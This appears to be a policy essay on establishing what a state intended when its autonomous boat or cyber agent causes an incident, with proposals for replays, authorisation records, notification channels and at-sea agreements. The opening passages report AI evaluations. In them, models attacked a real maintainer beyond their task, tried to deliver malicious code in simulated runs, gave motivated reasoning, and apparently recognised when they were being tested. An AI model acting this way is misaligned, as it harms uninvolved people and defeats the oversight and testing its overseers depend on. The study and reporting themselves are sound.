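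Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it still attacked in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four additions to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25.

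The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. A machine's written reasoning may therefore not be a reliable account of why it acted. If the patrol boat's software had written that the cutter was a practice target, State B could not conclude that State A had told the software this, or that the software would otherwise have held its fire.

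Nobody suspects the institute of wanting the attack, and replaying the model could not have shown what its staff wanted. Axios reported that the staff had not told the models to avoid the internet. An explicit ban stopped most attacks in the replays, which suggests that the staff might have prevented this one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers put the ban in the model's summary, whereas a real operator would more likely put it in the original instructions.

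The team also tested whether such attacks would recur in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether these models behaved better or were only more alert to tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. A replay is much weaker evidence if the system may have recognized it as a replay.

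State A could replay the encounter with the cutter by running the boat's software 1,000 times on the recorded sensor data. If the gun fires in 300 runs, an accident becomes much easier to believe. If it never fires, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and State B will want to know whether somebody sent a command. But a rate that low could still produce an accident in a fleet that has several hundred such encounters a year.

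A guilty navy could present a copy of the boat's software altered to fire easily. To guard against this, the navy would have to deposit a fingerprint of the software before the boat sailed. Even if the copy is authentic and often fires, somebody could have chosen the boat for that reason.

Both investigations depended on access and cooperation that State B, as a rival, would not get from State A's navy. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, and the British researchers had run the original test themselves and could read the models' full reasoning. Both teams also had to stay on good terms with the companies. METR acknowledged that, in drafting, it took into account the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

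A neutral laboratory might run the replays instead. State B would supply its film and the cutter's track, and would receive only a count of how often the gun fired. State A could object that, with enough different scenes, State B would learn what makes the gun fire and what the boat cannot detect. The two states could limit the tests to small variations on the actual encounter. Even these tests would expose something of military value, so State A would be unlikely to agree unless it expected the result to help its case.

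### Whose system, who deployed it and who commanded it

Replays and logs concern the machine, so to learn what its principal wanted, State B would most like to see the authorisation record, the document in which somebody approved the deployment and its limits. Malik and colleagues propose separating three findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. The third finding depends on whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful use.

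They apply the scheme to Stuxnet, Volt Typhoon and NotPetya. The NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017.

| Operation | Whose system acted? | Who deployed it? | Who commanded the deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong evidence | Not established | Not established |
| NotPetya | Resolved, through a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers | Undocumented | Undocumented |
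| Volt Typhoon | Weak evidence, though the US government named China | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved on public evidence |

The paper's abstract describes legal attribution as resolvable in these cases, which is more optimistic than its findings justify. No authorisation record is public for any of the three. For NotPetya, it is still unclear who approved letting the software spread beyond Ukraine. That is also the main question about intent, since Russia may have wanted to hurt Ukraine and either not cared about the damage elsewhere or not expected it.

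Even a complete set of findings would not establish intent, because a commander who should have known of a danger may not have wanted the result.

Authorisation records are hard to see even from inside the state. Malik and colleagues examined legislative oversight bodies in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States. They concluded that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a report on a particular cyber operation before it ended. But for American operations under military authority, different rules require only quarterly briefings on cyber activity.

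They propose that governments notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm that officials had reviewed the operation and judged it proportionate, but would withhold the underlying evidence to protect secrets. The notice would also list the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, the details State B would most want, but the public would see only a redacted summary. To discourage bluffing, the legislators could question the reviewing officials in closed session, on the theory that several people will struggle to keep up a false story. The authors know of no direct test of that theory. Even so, a finding signed by State A's opposition politicians might persuade State B more than a statement from State A's defence ministry.

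### Reporting an incident at once

State B's cabinet will probably meet before anyone has finished a replay, but an agreed notification channel could at least get State A's account to the meeting. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. It required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war.

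For uncrewed craft, War on the Rocks suggests a way to announce that a vessel has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. A warning sent before the shot would be far more useful than a later explanation because the cutter could move away. It would also be better evidence, since State A would have sent it before knowing whether it would have anything to explain.

A navy may hesitate to announce that an armed boat full of secret equipment is adrift. It could limit the notice to the boat's position, whether it carries weapons and how close others can safely approach. State A would be more willing to send the notice if State B had promised not to keep the boat. The 2014 American-Chinese memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air already includes a rule against boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but it appears to exclude uncrewed warships.

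State A could also send a false notice and then order the shot. The agreement could discourage this by requiring State A to recall every boat of the same model until inspectors had found the fault. An innocent navy would want to recall them anyway, but one using the boats to intimidate State B would lose the use of the whole fleet for a while. State B could also compare the notices with its own radar records. If State A has reported a dozen harmless breakdowns over the years, a thirteenth report is more believable than a first report that coincides with damage to a cutter.

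A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. War on the Rocks observed in 2024 that Chinese officials seemed to treat military channels as a reward for good American behaviour, so the channels may be closed when the two countries most need them.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for uncrewed boats

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covered much the same behaviour as State A's patrol. It required ships shadowing other ships to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns at passing ships. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and the two sides met every year to review the agreement.

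Under the 1972 agreement, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, so the patrol boat doesn't qualify. According to War on the Rocks, the Russian fighter's manoeuvres against the American drone over the Black Sea would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea has a similar gap. Under the American-Chinese memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but the memorandum doesn't mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. State A and State B would need rules on both, since State A could blame the shot on jamming if a cutter had jammed the boat. The rules would also have to cover coastguards, because the 1972 agreement covers only warships and naval auxiliaries.

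Both sides can film how close a boat comes and where its gun points, so they can check compliance with such an agreement without revealing their software. War on the Rocks makes the same argument for concentrating on behaviour that the parties can verify. It also suggests that states define areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed, but compliance with that would be harder to check because a gun or missile may be below deck.

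Bluffing is a bigger problem, because a state planning one deniable shot could follow the rules until then, and 200 correct patrols would make the shot look more like an accident. The agreement would better expose a state that regularly intimidates its neighbour. If State A's boats aim their guns at cutters every week, State B will have film of it. India and China had several agreements on their disputed border, and their troops still fought deadly clashes there in 2020, though according to War on the Rocks the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

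If negotiations fail, one state could declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. A state could easily declare this without intending to follow through, so State B should pay more attention to how the boats behave in the following year.

### Published rules on autonomy

Directive 3000.09 is the American model for published rules on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a foreign network.

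If State A had a rule like this, State B could ask after the shot whether the boat had passed both reviews and who had signed them. State A might reasonably refuse to hand over its test data, but it would have more trouble explaining why it could not produce a signature and a date.

A government can publish a strict policy and quietly make exceptions. The American directive allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews for urgent military need, and a foreign state may never learn of a waiver. The directive's word "appropriate" is also vague enough to cover a great deal. State A could reduce suspicion of secret waivers by publishing the number granted each year, or by promising that no armed boat will patrol near foreign ships under a waiver. A later discovery that it had broken that promise would count heavily against it.

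The American rules are also changing. The June 2026 memorandum set a September deadline for updating the directive, and annual reviews will follow. A government that wants to judge an American system by the directive therefore has to establish which version applied when officials approved that system, and may need to do so again for next year's model.
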